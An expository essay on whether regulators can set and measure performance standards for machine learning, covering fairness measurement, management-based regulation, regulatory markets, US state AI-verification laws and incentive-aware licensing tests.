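# Performance-based regulation of machine learning and the problem of measuring fairness, explainability and safety

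## What a performance standard is and what it needs

Under performance-based regulation, a rule sets a result and the regulated firm chooses how to reach it. Such a rule is called a performance standard. Examples include a limit on the sulphur dioxide that may leave a power station's chimney and a requirement that everyone can get out of a building within a set time. Governments have used performance standards for decades to control pollution and to make vehicles and buildings safer. These standards are harder to apply to machine learning, the technology behind most of today's artificial intelligence, than to chimney emissions. People want machine-learning systems to be fair, explainable and safe, but it is far from settled how a regulator would measure any of these qualities.

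Machine learning is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. To help a firm sort job applications, for example, a programmer could write a rule that gives ten points for a relevant degree and five for each year of experience. With machine learning, the firm instead supplies records of past applicants together with some result, such as how managers later rated the people it hired. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its scores come close to the recorded results, and the firm then uses the model to score new applicants. In a large model, nobody can easily work out from those numbers what rule the model applies. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, stresses how varied such systems are. Hospitals use them to detect cancer and card companies use them to flag fraud, and the same algorithm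 can perform differently over time as it takes in new data.

### Ways of regulating a hiring model

Suppose a government fears that the hiring model will reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. It could write a prescriptive rule, which tells the firm what to do or what to build into its product. The rule might forbid the firm from using applicants' sex as an input to the model, or require a minimum number of women's records in the training data. An inspector can check compliance quickly, but compliance may not prevent the disparity, because a model can often infer an omitted characteristic from other data.

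A performance standard would specify the result the firm must achieve. It might require that, when equal numbers of qualified men and women apply, the model selects at least 95 women for interview for every 100 men. The firm could collect better data, drop some inputs or scrap the model, as long as it met that ratio.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to look for ways its model could discriminate, plan how to prevent them, monitor the model in use and keep records that an inspector can read. The regulator prescribes neither the model's design nor its results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how this works in food safety. A meat processor must chart its production line, find the points where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, and write down what staff will do when a reading exceeds that limit. The paper classifies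 regulation by the stage of a firm's work it targets. Management rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules to actions, and performance standards to results.

The government could also order the firm to publish facts about the model, such as its purpose, the data behind it and its test results. Some large technology companies already do this voluntarily in documents called model cards. Coglianese and Lazer classify mandatory disclosure by its purpose. Disclosure is itself the goal if it is meant to inform applicants, but it is an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers notice what their firm does to other people.

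The government could instead give the firm no detailed instructions and make it pay when a rejected applicant proves discrimination. Liability after harm still affects what firms do beforehand. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives the example of maintenance staff putting out wet-floor signs, a precaution that the threat of paying for a fall can prompt without any rule requiring it.

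The National Academies point out that some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that require risk analyses and safety programmes. Those are management rules, and a firm can comply with them fully without reaching any particular level of safety.

### Kinds of performance standard

Performance standards vary considerably. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a workshop where officials from a dozen government agencies and a group of researchers compared experiences. Several of the distinctions it records matter for machine learning.

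Standards can be loosely or tightly specified. A loosely specified railway rule requires that vegetation beside the track "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tightly specified one requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. Anyone with a tape measure can check the tight rule. The loose rule requires judgment, so the railway can't be sure what the next inspector will accept. But three feet may be more than safety requires on one stretch of line and less on another. For a hiring model, "do not discriminate" is a loosely specified standard, and a ratio of 95 women per 100 men is a tightly specified one.

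Regulators can also base a standard on measured or predicted performance. A monitoring device in a chimney measures what a plant emits. Regulators cannot wait for a meltdown to find out whether a nuclear plant is safe, so engineers simulate the plant and the regulator judges the simulation. Simulations cannot cover every scenario, and they depend on assumptions, such as how people will react to a fire alarm. One workshop participant worried that firms would fall into "legitimate self-delusion", interpreting their own models in ways that suit them. A firm can assess a hiring model by either method, testing it on old applications before using it or counting the people the model sends to interview once it is in use.

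Performance standards also differ in how close the regulated quantity is to the rule's goal. An aviation authority might require airlines to prevent injuries from crashes, which is the goal itself, or it might only require aircraft to have enough engine power to climb quickly to cruising altitude, which is one small contribution to that goal. Rules close to the goal leave firms more freedom, but they make it harder to hold a single firm responsible. For example, a river's water quality depends on everyone upstream, while a pipe's owner controls what comes out of it.

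In practice, the line between performance standards and prescriptive rules is blurred. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, cite an American court that said a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark hardly differs from a rule requiring headlights. They answer that infrared equipment may one day do the job more cheaply, and that only the rule about seeing would allow it. Regulators sometimes compromise by prescribing a design but letting a firm use an alternative if it can show that the alternative performs as well.

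### Why governments favour performance standards

The US government has officially preferred performance standards for decades. In 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 told agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, and in 2003 guidance the White House budget office called such standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards". The reason, according to Montgomery and colleagues, is that a firm knows its own operations better than a regulator does, so it can find the cheapest way to comply. A limit on car emissions lets engineers try anything that works, whereas a rule requiring a particular catalytic converter gives them no reason to look for something better and guarantees its maker a market.

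The reasoning is sound within its limits, but it has had little testing. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other rules and found none. Sixteen years later, Montgomery and colleagues could cite a handful of studies of particular programmes, several of them discouraging. When New Zealand moved to a performance-based building code, flexibility without enough accountability led to worse outcomes. In the United States, petrol content rules that gave refiners flexibility did not reduce ozone pollution. Small firms may not want the freedom, since some would rather be told what to do than pay to find out. The usual case for performance standards therefore rests more on economic theory than on a record of results, though this does not show that prescriptive rules do better in general. *The Limits of Performance-Based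 Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns against treating performance standards as a panacea.

### The four requirements

Performance standards depend, according to Coglianese and colleagues, on the ability of government agencies to "specify, measure, and monitor performance". An older scheme by the economist David Hemenway, which Montgomery and colleagues quote, breaks a standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. Put together, these come to four things that a working performance standard needs:

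1. A defined outcome, so that firm and regulator mean the same thing by the result.
2. A valid measure of that outcome, meaning a quantity that really tracks it.
3. A threshold, the level of the measure at which a firm passes or fails.
4. A way to monitor compliance, with someone able to take the readings and trust them.

A limit on chimney emissions meets all four requirements. The outcome is less sulphur dioxide in the air. The measure is the weight of gas released for each unit of heat in the fuel, and an instrument in the chimney can record the gas continuously. US federal regulations (eCFR) set the threshold at 0.80 pounds per million British thermal units of heat for certain power-plant boilers outside the continental United States that burn liquid or gaseous fuels. Compliance depends on a rolling 30-day average, so a single hour's reading does not by itself determine whether a plant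 complies.

Even here, somebody has to choose the number. A regulator can start from risk and ask how much pollution people can tolerate, but the relation between dose and illness is often poorly understood. Or it can start from what equipment can achieve, which leaves open how much pollution is safe to breathe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the second approach in January 2026. Its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines by first identifying the best available system for reducing them, which for one class of turbine is controlled combustion followed by catalytic treatment of the exhaust. An EPA fact sheet (2026) mentions an existing small turbine for which no available combustion controls could meet a limit of 42 parts per million. It also says which hourly limits apply when a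 turbine is burning natural gas and running above 70 per cent of its rated load, with separate limits for other fuels and lighter loads. A threshold therefore means little until the rule specifies how and when to measure emissions.

Monitoring can become a large undertaking. The EPA spent decades refining its test procedures so that engine makers could choose how to cut nitrogen oxides, and manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to follow those procedures. Volkswagen still cheated on emissions tests, using software that made its cars run differently during testing.

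Like the chimney limit, the hiring standard has a threshold, and the firm can count whom it sends to interview, but no instrument can detect whether an applicant is "qualified". Later sections apply the same four requirements to fairness, explainability, safety and the behaviour of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The requirement for valid measurement is the hardest to meet.

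### Constructs, proxies and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply to machine learning the methods social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe directly. Such things are called constructs, and examples include a person's social standing and a teacher's effectiveness. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for a construct, as income often does for social standing. Every choice of proxy involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between construct and proxy that designers could have found by stating and testing their assumptions.

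They begin with height, which is about as easy to measure as anything about a person. Each reading ĥ equals the true height h plus an error ε:

ĥ = h + ε

If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The average of a million of these self-reported heights is still too high, and the data also overstate the difference between the sexes.

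Random error reduces a measure's reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Systematic error reduces its validity, the degree to which it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure can also be reliable without being valid, like bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high.

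Validity is a matter of degree, and no single test establishes it. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | With income as the proxy for social standing, a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records miss crimes that led to no arrest, and include false arrests |
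| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | A measure of social standing that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Readings of height should give some idea of weight |
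| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers know about the construct? | People with lower measured standing should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Schools that relied on test-based scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test |

The example most relevant to regulation comes from American health care. Some hospitals use a model to choose which patients with complex illnesses most need extra help. Need is a construct, so the designers of many such models used the cost of care as a proxy. But patients who have trouble getting care run up lower costs than equally sick patients who get it easily. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach recount, examined one of these models and found that only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally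 healthy. A model can have this flaw and still predict costs very well, so this one might have passed a performance standard based on the accuracy of those predictions.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. Two models that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree with each other, so their agreement is little evidence that either is accurate. The hiring standard can have the same problem. Suppose the regulator uses managers' past ratings to judge who is qualified, and those managers rated women lower for equal work. A model that has learned the same bias can then satisfy the 95-in-100 rule while still rejecting good candidates.

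Researchers have since used this vocabulary for more than fairness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies it to the use of one language model to grade another's output, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it to tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

Some constructs have a further problem that better instruments cannot fix. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what it is. Some traditions of measurement require agreement on one meaning before measurement begins. Jacobs and Wallach think that impractical and ask only that those measuring fairness state which meaning they have chosen. A researcher who does this is simply being open, but a regulator who does it imposes a choice of values on every firm under the rule. Coglianese also doubts that regulators can state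 what they want from machine learning precisely enough to specify a meaning.

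## The view that outcomes cannot be specified, so firms' management should be regulated

Coglianese's doubt is part of a longer argument he published in 2023. He starts from the differences among machine-learning systems and concludes that governments should mostly regulate how firms manage them.

### From variety to management

Coglianese points out that an algorithm is only mathematics and creates no problem for society until somebody uses it. Regulators therefore have to deal with uses, which cause very different problems. Online retailers' pricing software can weaken competition, a self-driving car can endanger pedestrians, and a hiring model can discriminate. A single model can also have several uses. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has said that it may use its image classifiers both to flag harmful content and to recommend posts. If a classifier mislabels an image, the first system might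 leave harmful content online, while the second might only recommend a post that doesn't interest the user.

Models also differ in design. Some are decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, and others are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of small calculations. Firms often combine several models in one product and later replace them with newer ones. Even an unchanged hiring model might do worse if a new kind of degree brought in applicants unlike any in its training data.

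Because the problems vary so much, Coglianese opposes a single regulator for AI, which the US congressman Ted Lieu had proposed. Its staff might understand algorithms, but they could not also know enough about stock markets, medical devices and cars. He would rather existing agencies regulated machine learning in their own fields. He thinks these agencies will also struggle with variety, since two firms that use machine learning for the same purpose may have different algorithms and data.

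A prescriptive rule would require the regulator to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their models, and Coglianese thinks regulators will almost never know enough to do that. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) adds that training a neural network is sensitive to small changes in data, settings and hardware, so engineers cannot produce exactly the same model twice. Even a regulator who dictated the design would not know how the finished model would behave.

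A performance standard avoids that difficulty by leaving the design to the firm. But the regulator must be able to state the outcome clearly enough to monitor it, and must have the staff and equipment to do so. Coglianese accepts that this will sometimes be possible, when machine learning is part of a larger system that people can observe independently, test and monitor. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a car whose brakes use AI. The regulator can reasonably expect those brakes to pass the same test as any others, and an inspector can measure how quickly the car stops without knowing anything about the model.

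Coglianese thinks regulators are unlikely in many cases to develop clear enough tests for algorithms. His main evidence is the voluntary guidelines that standard-setting organisations had produced by 2023, which called for algorithms with outcomes that are "fair", "safe" and "explainable". These guidelines may help a firm to think about its work, but he writes that they are "far from operational". They don't define the outcomes or supply a measure, threshold or means of monitoring, so an engineer who reads that a hiring model must be fair does not learn what to count, and an inspector does not learn which result is a failure. Coglianese also asks "Exactly how safe is safe enough?", because the threshold is unclear even for safety, which may seem easier to define than fairness.

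A legislature could use the word "fair" in a binding law without defining it. Coglianese and Crum discuss this possibility in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, citing Brazilian AI legislation as an example. They treat such a law as a form of liability, since a firm finds out whether it has complied only when somebody judges its conduct afterwards. Their 2025 objection to performance standards therefore applies only to tightly specified ones. In 2003 Coglianese and his co-authors had also counted loosely specified rules as performance standards, such as the one about vegetation beside railway tracks.

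Coglianese turns to management-based regulation after setting aside prescriptive rules and most performance standards. This approach does not require a regulator to know as much as the firm, or to specify and measure every outcome that matters, and a firm can revise its plans as its models change. Governments already use it where the sources of risk are varied and keep changing, as in food processing and the security of chemical plants. Coglianese also saw AI policy moving toward this approach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary framework under which firms would set up teams and procedures for finding risks, testing software and keeping records. Canada required its own federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them, and the European Union had proposed similar duties for companies. He warns that the required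 assessments can become routine paperwork.

*Leashes, not guardrails* compares management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs a person holding the other end. A guardrail works only if engineers know where the road runs, and people keep putting AI to unforeseen uses. Coglianese and Crum include fixed performance levels as well as prescribed designs among the guardrails. They would still allow some guardrails, alongside management duties, where a problem is well understood. For instance, a rule might require a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis hotline when someone asks it how to harm themselves.

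Management-based regulation still requires someone to decide what counts as a good result. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum expect firms to set their own internal "performance standards", because firms know better than regulators how people use their products and what can go wrong. The firm in the hiring example would have to choose its own definition of fairness and its own test, and it might not do that any better than a regulator could.

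### Models with many functions

The case against performance standards is strongest for general-purpose models, such as large language models. These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Coglianese and Crum compare a model that only detects tumours to a surgeon's scalpel, and a large language model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can list what a scalpel is for and what counts as doing it badly. But Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models, many of which the developers had not planned.

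Their main example is a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A regulator could write a workable standard for that job. The outcome would be that the kitchen receives what the customer asked for, the measure would be the share of orders with a mistake, and the threshold might be one in two hundred. An inspector could compare recordings of customers with the kitchen's tickets.

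Then the restaurant lets the model answer questions about ingredients, and a customer with a severe allergy asks whether a sauce contains peanuts. A wrong answer could kill the customer, but the model's record on orders is little evidence of how often it would give one. If the restaurant also lets the model chat with customers, it may insult them, which the standard does not cover either. Coglianese and Crum conclude that performance standards will be incomplete unless the regulator can specify every problem in advance. They add that even the problems a regulator foresees may be very hard to test for and monitor.

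The key feature of this example is the range of jobs the restaurant gives the model. The paper accepts that a general-purpose model can do a narrow job. If a firm builds one into a tool that only checks legal citations, a performance standard might suit the tool. But keeping the use narrow is difficult. The restaurant could start answering allergy questions with the same model, so an inspector who looked only for changes in the software could miss the change in risk.

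An incomplete performance standard can still be worth keeping. A limit on sulphur dioxide does nothing about mercury, but that is no reason to abolish it. Similarly, the restaurant's regulator could keep the rule on orders and add one on allergens. The restaurant example supports only the weaker conclusion that performance standards cannot be the only protection against a model whose uses keep growing. Coglianese and Crum would probably agree, since they recommend combining different kinds of regulation.

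### Evidence from older performance standards

Coglianese was sceptical of performance standards well before he wrote about machine learning. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, his 2017 essay in The Regulatory Review, describes four ways they go wrong. The first is conflict. Flexible rules are supposed to make regulation less adversarial, but businesses and environmental groups have repeatedly sued the EPA over its emission limits. The second is fraud and gaming, in which a firm uses its freedom to evade the rule. The third is "teaching to the test", which means meeting the letter of a standard in a way that does little for its purpose. The fourth is tunnel vision, which occurs when a regulator sets a standard for one goal and firms meet it at the expense of another.

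Volkswagen is his example of fraud. For about seven years the company evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, its software turned the full pollution controls on only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The outcome, the measure and the threshold were all sound, but monitoring failed. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators became suspicious only after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars on the road. Because the software was built to detect the official test, a more demanding laboratory test might not have caught the cheating.

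The EPA had encountered a similar trick in the 1990s with heavy-truck engines. An earlier essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the official test, in which a laboratory ran each engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force and averaged the emissions. Engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to improve performance, which raised emissions. The EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement* reports that seven manufacturers had sold 1.3 million such engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to penalties of $83.4 million, though they disputed having installed illegal devices. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash,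 says the extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

In the truck case the measure was invalid because the laboratory average no longer tracked what trucks emitted on long journeys, which was what the EPA cared about. Monitoring also failed, because the agency relied on laboratory tests for so long. Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance rule can only be as effective as the test it relies on.

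Coglianese uses child-resistant caps as an example of tunnel vision. Regulators required containers that children could not open, but adults also struggled to open them, and some left the caps off, which put children at risk again. He writes that regulators took years to produce a standard that covered both children and adults. But the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) shows that since 1970 the law had required packaging to be significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The regulations already included a test for each.

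For the children's test, a tester gave packages to 200 children aged between 42 and 51 months. A package passed if at least 85 per cent of them could not open it within five minutes, and at least 80 per cent still could not after a demonstration and five more minutes. For the adults' test, 90 out of 100 people aged 18 to 45 had to open the package, and close it again if it was reclosable, within five minutes. Many packages that met the adults' requirement were still annoying to use. In a Commission study of 800 people in the same age range, between 22 and 64 per cent found such packages difficult, depending on the type. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42 per cent of those gave difficulty as the reason.

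So the regulators had defined the right outcome but measured it badly. Being able to open a bottle within five minutes is a poor proxy for finding it easy, and a panel with nobody over 45 left out many of the people who take the most medicine. In 1995 the Commission replaced the panel with adults aged 50 to 70, who would have five minutes to open the package and then one minute to open and close it again. The change took 15 years, from the start of the process in 1983 until the Commission required compliance in 1998. Even so, the Commission credited the packaging law with a significant reduction in childhood poisonings. The caps are also evidence that a performance standard with a flawed test can do some good while regulators improve it.

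Early air bags had a similar flaw. They protected many people but killed some children and small adults in crashes that were otherwise minor. A proposal in the Federal Register (1998) explains that the crash tests then in force used only dummies the size of an average adult man, so manufacturers designed air bags that opened with a force suited to him. The measure was again invalid because it covered only one kind of occupant. The proposal added dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. In 2000 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, which required future air bags to pose less risk, particularly to small women and young children.

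These cases are good evidence that a test can fail to serve its purpose even when people agree on the purpose and can measure it with ordinary instruments. A regulator of machine learning should expect at least as much trouble. A hiring model is software, like the program in Volkswagen's cars, so a firm could make it behave differently during an inspection. But Coglianese chose the cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how often performance standards fail or whether prescriptive rules would have done better. He concedes that gaming and tunnel vision can arise under any kind of regulation, though he thinks performance standards may make them more likely. In both the cap and air-bag cases, regulators responded by writing a better performance test.

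### Whether the outcomes are unmeasurable or only unspecified

In the 2023 article, Coglianese writes that "it remains to be seen" whether and how regulators could define fairness and explainability more precisely. He concludes that if regulators cannot state such outcomes in terms they can measure and monitor, it is hard to see how they could rely on performance standards. He repeated this almost word for word in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review in January 2024. He shows that the guidelines of the time had not specified these outcomes, but not that specifying them is impossible.

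He is pessimistic because of variety, but different kinds of variety have different consequences. Variety in design is a reason to prefer performance standards to prescriptive rules. The limit on sulphur dioxide applies whatever burner a power station uses, and a limit on a hiring model's errors could apply whether the model is a decision tree or a neural network.

Machine learning has too many uses for a single performance standard to cover them all, but regulators could still set separate standards for hiring models, tumour detectors and braking systems. Coglianese's own proposal to leave regulation to specialist agencies would suit that arrangement well, since each agency would have to define outcomes only in its own field. Outcomes would still be difficult to specify for general-purpose models, because one product can be used in many fields.

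Change over time mostly makes monitoring more expensive. A model that passed in January may fail in June, so the regulator would need to test it repeatedly or require the firm to monitor it continuously, as power stations do with their emissions. For some models and outcomes, frequent testing may cost too much or reveal too little.

A better reason to think that some outcomes will be hard to specify is Jacobs and Wallach's point that fairness is essentially contested. For the caps, "not difficult for normal adults" was once as vague as "explainable" is in an AI guideline, and the Commission turned it into a number by choosing a panel, a time limit and a pass mark. Its first test was poor, but complaints and surveys could reveal the mistake because everyone had roughly the same idea of a cap that is hard to open. People who disagree about fairness, however, may look at the same results from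 a hiring model and draw opposite conclusions about whether the test works.

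## The view that regulators can set outcomes and measure them

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, and Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, share Coglianese's doubts about how much regulators know. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they still propose that a government choose the outcomes it wants from AI, license private regulators to achieve them, and check whether those regulators succeed. Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI, so both had ties to companies that such a scheme might cover.

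Hadfield and Clark object to management-based regulation because it can leave undecided how much risk is acceptable. In their reading, the European Union's proposed AI Act never settled this. It required makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document their data and keep logs, but left the details to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist largely of people employed by the companies that will use the standards. Engineers could reasonably settle the design of steam boilers among themselves because everyone wanted to prevent explosions, but Hadfield and Clark think voters and their representatives should decide how much discrimination or economic disruption to accept.

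### Regulatory markets

Under the proposal, a company that uses a hiring model would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The private regulator could write rules for the company, inspect it and fine it, or build software that monitors the model automatically. Several private regulators would compete for customers, and a company could switch between them. To get and keep a licence, each regulator would have to show the government that its methods achieved the required outcome. Unlike an ordinary performance standard, this scheme lets the private regulator choose the method.

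Hadfield and Clark sketch how the work might be divided in three industries.

| Industry | Outcome the government might set | What a private regulator might do | How the government might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | A limit on accident rates or congestion | Search data from the cars for risky behaviour | Track accidents and estimate each private regulator's share of any excess |
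| Banking | A minimum level of consumer access to credit, and traceable transactions | Require techniques that protect customers' data | Audit random samples of transactions for money laundering |
| Drones with facial recognition | A limit on the chance that malicious users get into the software, and similar identification rates across groups | Require security features and audit accuracy for each group | Try to break into the system |

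These are only illustrations, but the banking example shows how easily a check can measure the wrong thing, since an audit for money laundering would not measure whether consumers can get credit.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, while the licence guarantees a minimum quality. If the government cannot measure whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome, the cheapest and most lenient one will win customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and give two examples of weak oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight of their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation authority had too little money to supervise safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX properly before two of the aircraft crashed. A market may also fail to form if only two or three companies make a certain kind of AI, because that is too few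 customers to support several private regulators.

The scheme could reduce the government's work, since the government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would bring data from many customers. But the government would have to compare their results carefully. If one regulator's customers drive only in dry, quiet suburbs and another's drive in snowy cities, the first regulator's customers will have fewer accidents even if its methods are worse.

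Hadfield and Clark allow the government to state an outcome as a principle instead of a number, such as a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on protected groups. Somebody must then decide which impacts are unjustifiable. Hadfield and Clark criticise an international technical standard on bias in AI for treating discrimination as a matter of statistics, when courts and specialised agencies weigh statistics alongside other evidence. In another example, seven private regulators all try to ensure that facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one puts test cases before jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. Countries can therefore disagree about how to measure an outcome, but each still needs a way to tell whether a method works.

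### Bills for independent verification

American legislators have taken up a voluntary version of the idea. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for it, calls the private bodies independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets "outcome-based safety standards", licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that opt in gain a trusted mark and some legal clarity.

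California's bill, SB 813, changed a great deal on its way into law, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive versions. An early version gave developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified their model. A later one weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to try again with a different kind of legal protection. In 2026 legislators considered having a state commission write standards for assessing AI systems. A California State Assembly analysis describes two levels of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceed them.

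The law California enacted on 9 September 2026 has neither the commission nor the legal presumption. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing verifiers, and each applicant must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Companies do not have to hire a verifier. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, provided it does not depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

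A change in the definition of an audit matters especially for performance standards. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version defines it as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. Verifiers must still be able to assess a model's risks, but the audit has shifted from checking the system's results toward checking the company's management.

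The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) comes closer to a performance standard. It sets up a trial programme for up to five verifiers, running from October 2027 to March 2031. Applicants must list the harms they intend to prevent and, for each risk, propose an acceptable level, a measurable metric, a target and a way to keep checking. This covers all four requirements of a working performance standard. The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm it promised to guard against and the harm exposes a serious flaw in its methods.

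Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs that commission to study whether a framework for verifiers would be feasible. According to Fathom (2026), the two chambers passed the measure by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0.

These laws are weak evidence that governments can specify outcomes for AI. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, elected governments choose the outcomes and private bodies work out how to reach them. California and Connecticut instead ask private applicants to propose the measures, and Connecticut also asks them to propose the acceptable level of risk, although a state department decides whom to approve. Neither law has produced results yet. California's takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*,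 a press release from McNerney's office, and Connecticut's programme starts nine months later.

### Making bad models unprofitable to submit

Even when a measure has been agreed, companies know more about their models than the regulator does, and any test on a limited number of cases will sometimes give the wrong result. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* whether a regulator can design a test so that companies with good models choose to enter the market and companies whose models would fail choose to stay out.

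They assume that the regulator can see only how a model behaves on test cases. The evidence might be the size of the model's error on each case. If P is the full pattern of evidence that a model would produce over endless cases, the requirement is a threshold on some measure r of that pattern:

r(P) > τ

Here r could be the model's average accuracy and τ could be 90 per cent. The regulator sees only a sample from P.

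An ordinary pass-or-fail test can encourage companies to submit bad models. Suppose that a company pays a $1 million fee to take the test, that passing is worth $100 million, and that the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad models. A company with a bad model would collect $5 million on average for its $1 million fee, so it has reason to apply. The regulator could raise the fee above $5 million or cut the rate of wrongful passes below 1 per cent. But a very strict test may fail so many good models that their makers stay away. In a simulation where the fee was 15 per cent of the value of the market, Singh and colleagues found that nobody was willing to take part when the test was too strict.

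Their alternative resembles a bet that the company places on its own model. The company pays a fee, C, and receives a licence whose value changes with each test case. After n cases the licence is worth

C × (1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ))

up to a fixed maximum. Each h is the model's score on one case, and each λ is the size of the stake, which the company chooses before seeing that case's result.

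Suppose a model must be right more than 90 per cent of the time, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the company always sets λ at 0.5. Each right answer then raises the value of the licence by 5 per cent, and each wrong answer cuts it by 45 per cent. If the model is right exactly 90 per cent of the time, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, the licence loses an average of 2.5 per cent of its value per case, so the company cannot expect to recover the fee. At 95 per cent, the licence gains an average of 2.5 per cent per case, and in a typical run it would be worth a hundred times the fee after about 280 cases, if the maximum allowed it.

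Singh and colleagues tried a related method on bird photographs. In the training data, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could score well by using the background instead of the bird. The regulator wanted to keep such models out. The entry fee was 15 units, and a licence could be worth at most 250. After 300 photographs used to set up the test, the licence value of a model trained to rely less on the background rose to the maximum, while that of an ordinary model never recovered the entry fee.

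The paper's main theorem identifies the requirements for which this kind of scheme can work perfectly. Mixing models that fail such a requirement must never produce one that passes, and the set of failing patterns must be closed, a technical condition about its boundary. Suppose, for example, that a hiring model must be at least 80 per cent accurate for men and for women. One model is right about every man and 70 per cent of women, and another is right about every woman and 70 per cent of men, so both fail. But a company that tosses a coin to decide which model handles each applicant will be 85 per cent accurate for both sexes, and will pass.

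No licence can admit the mixture, which meets the requirement, and keep out both of the models that fail it. The expected value of a licence for the mixture is the average of its expected values for the two models, so if a company can't recover the fee with either failing model, it can't with the mixture either. If it can recover the fee with the mixture, it can also do so with at least one of the failing models. Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way to evade regulation without improving the underlying models. Someone who cares only about outcomes might answer that the mixture is still 85 per cent accurate for everyone. On either view, the regulator cannot admit every compliant company and keep out all the others.

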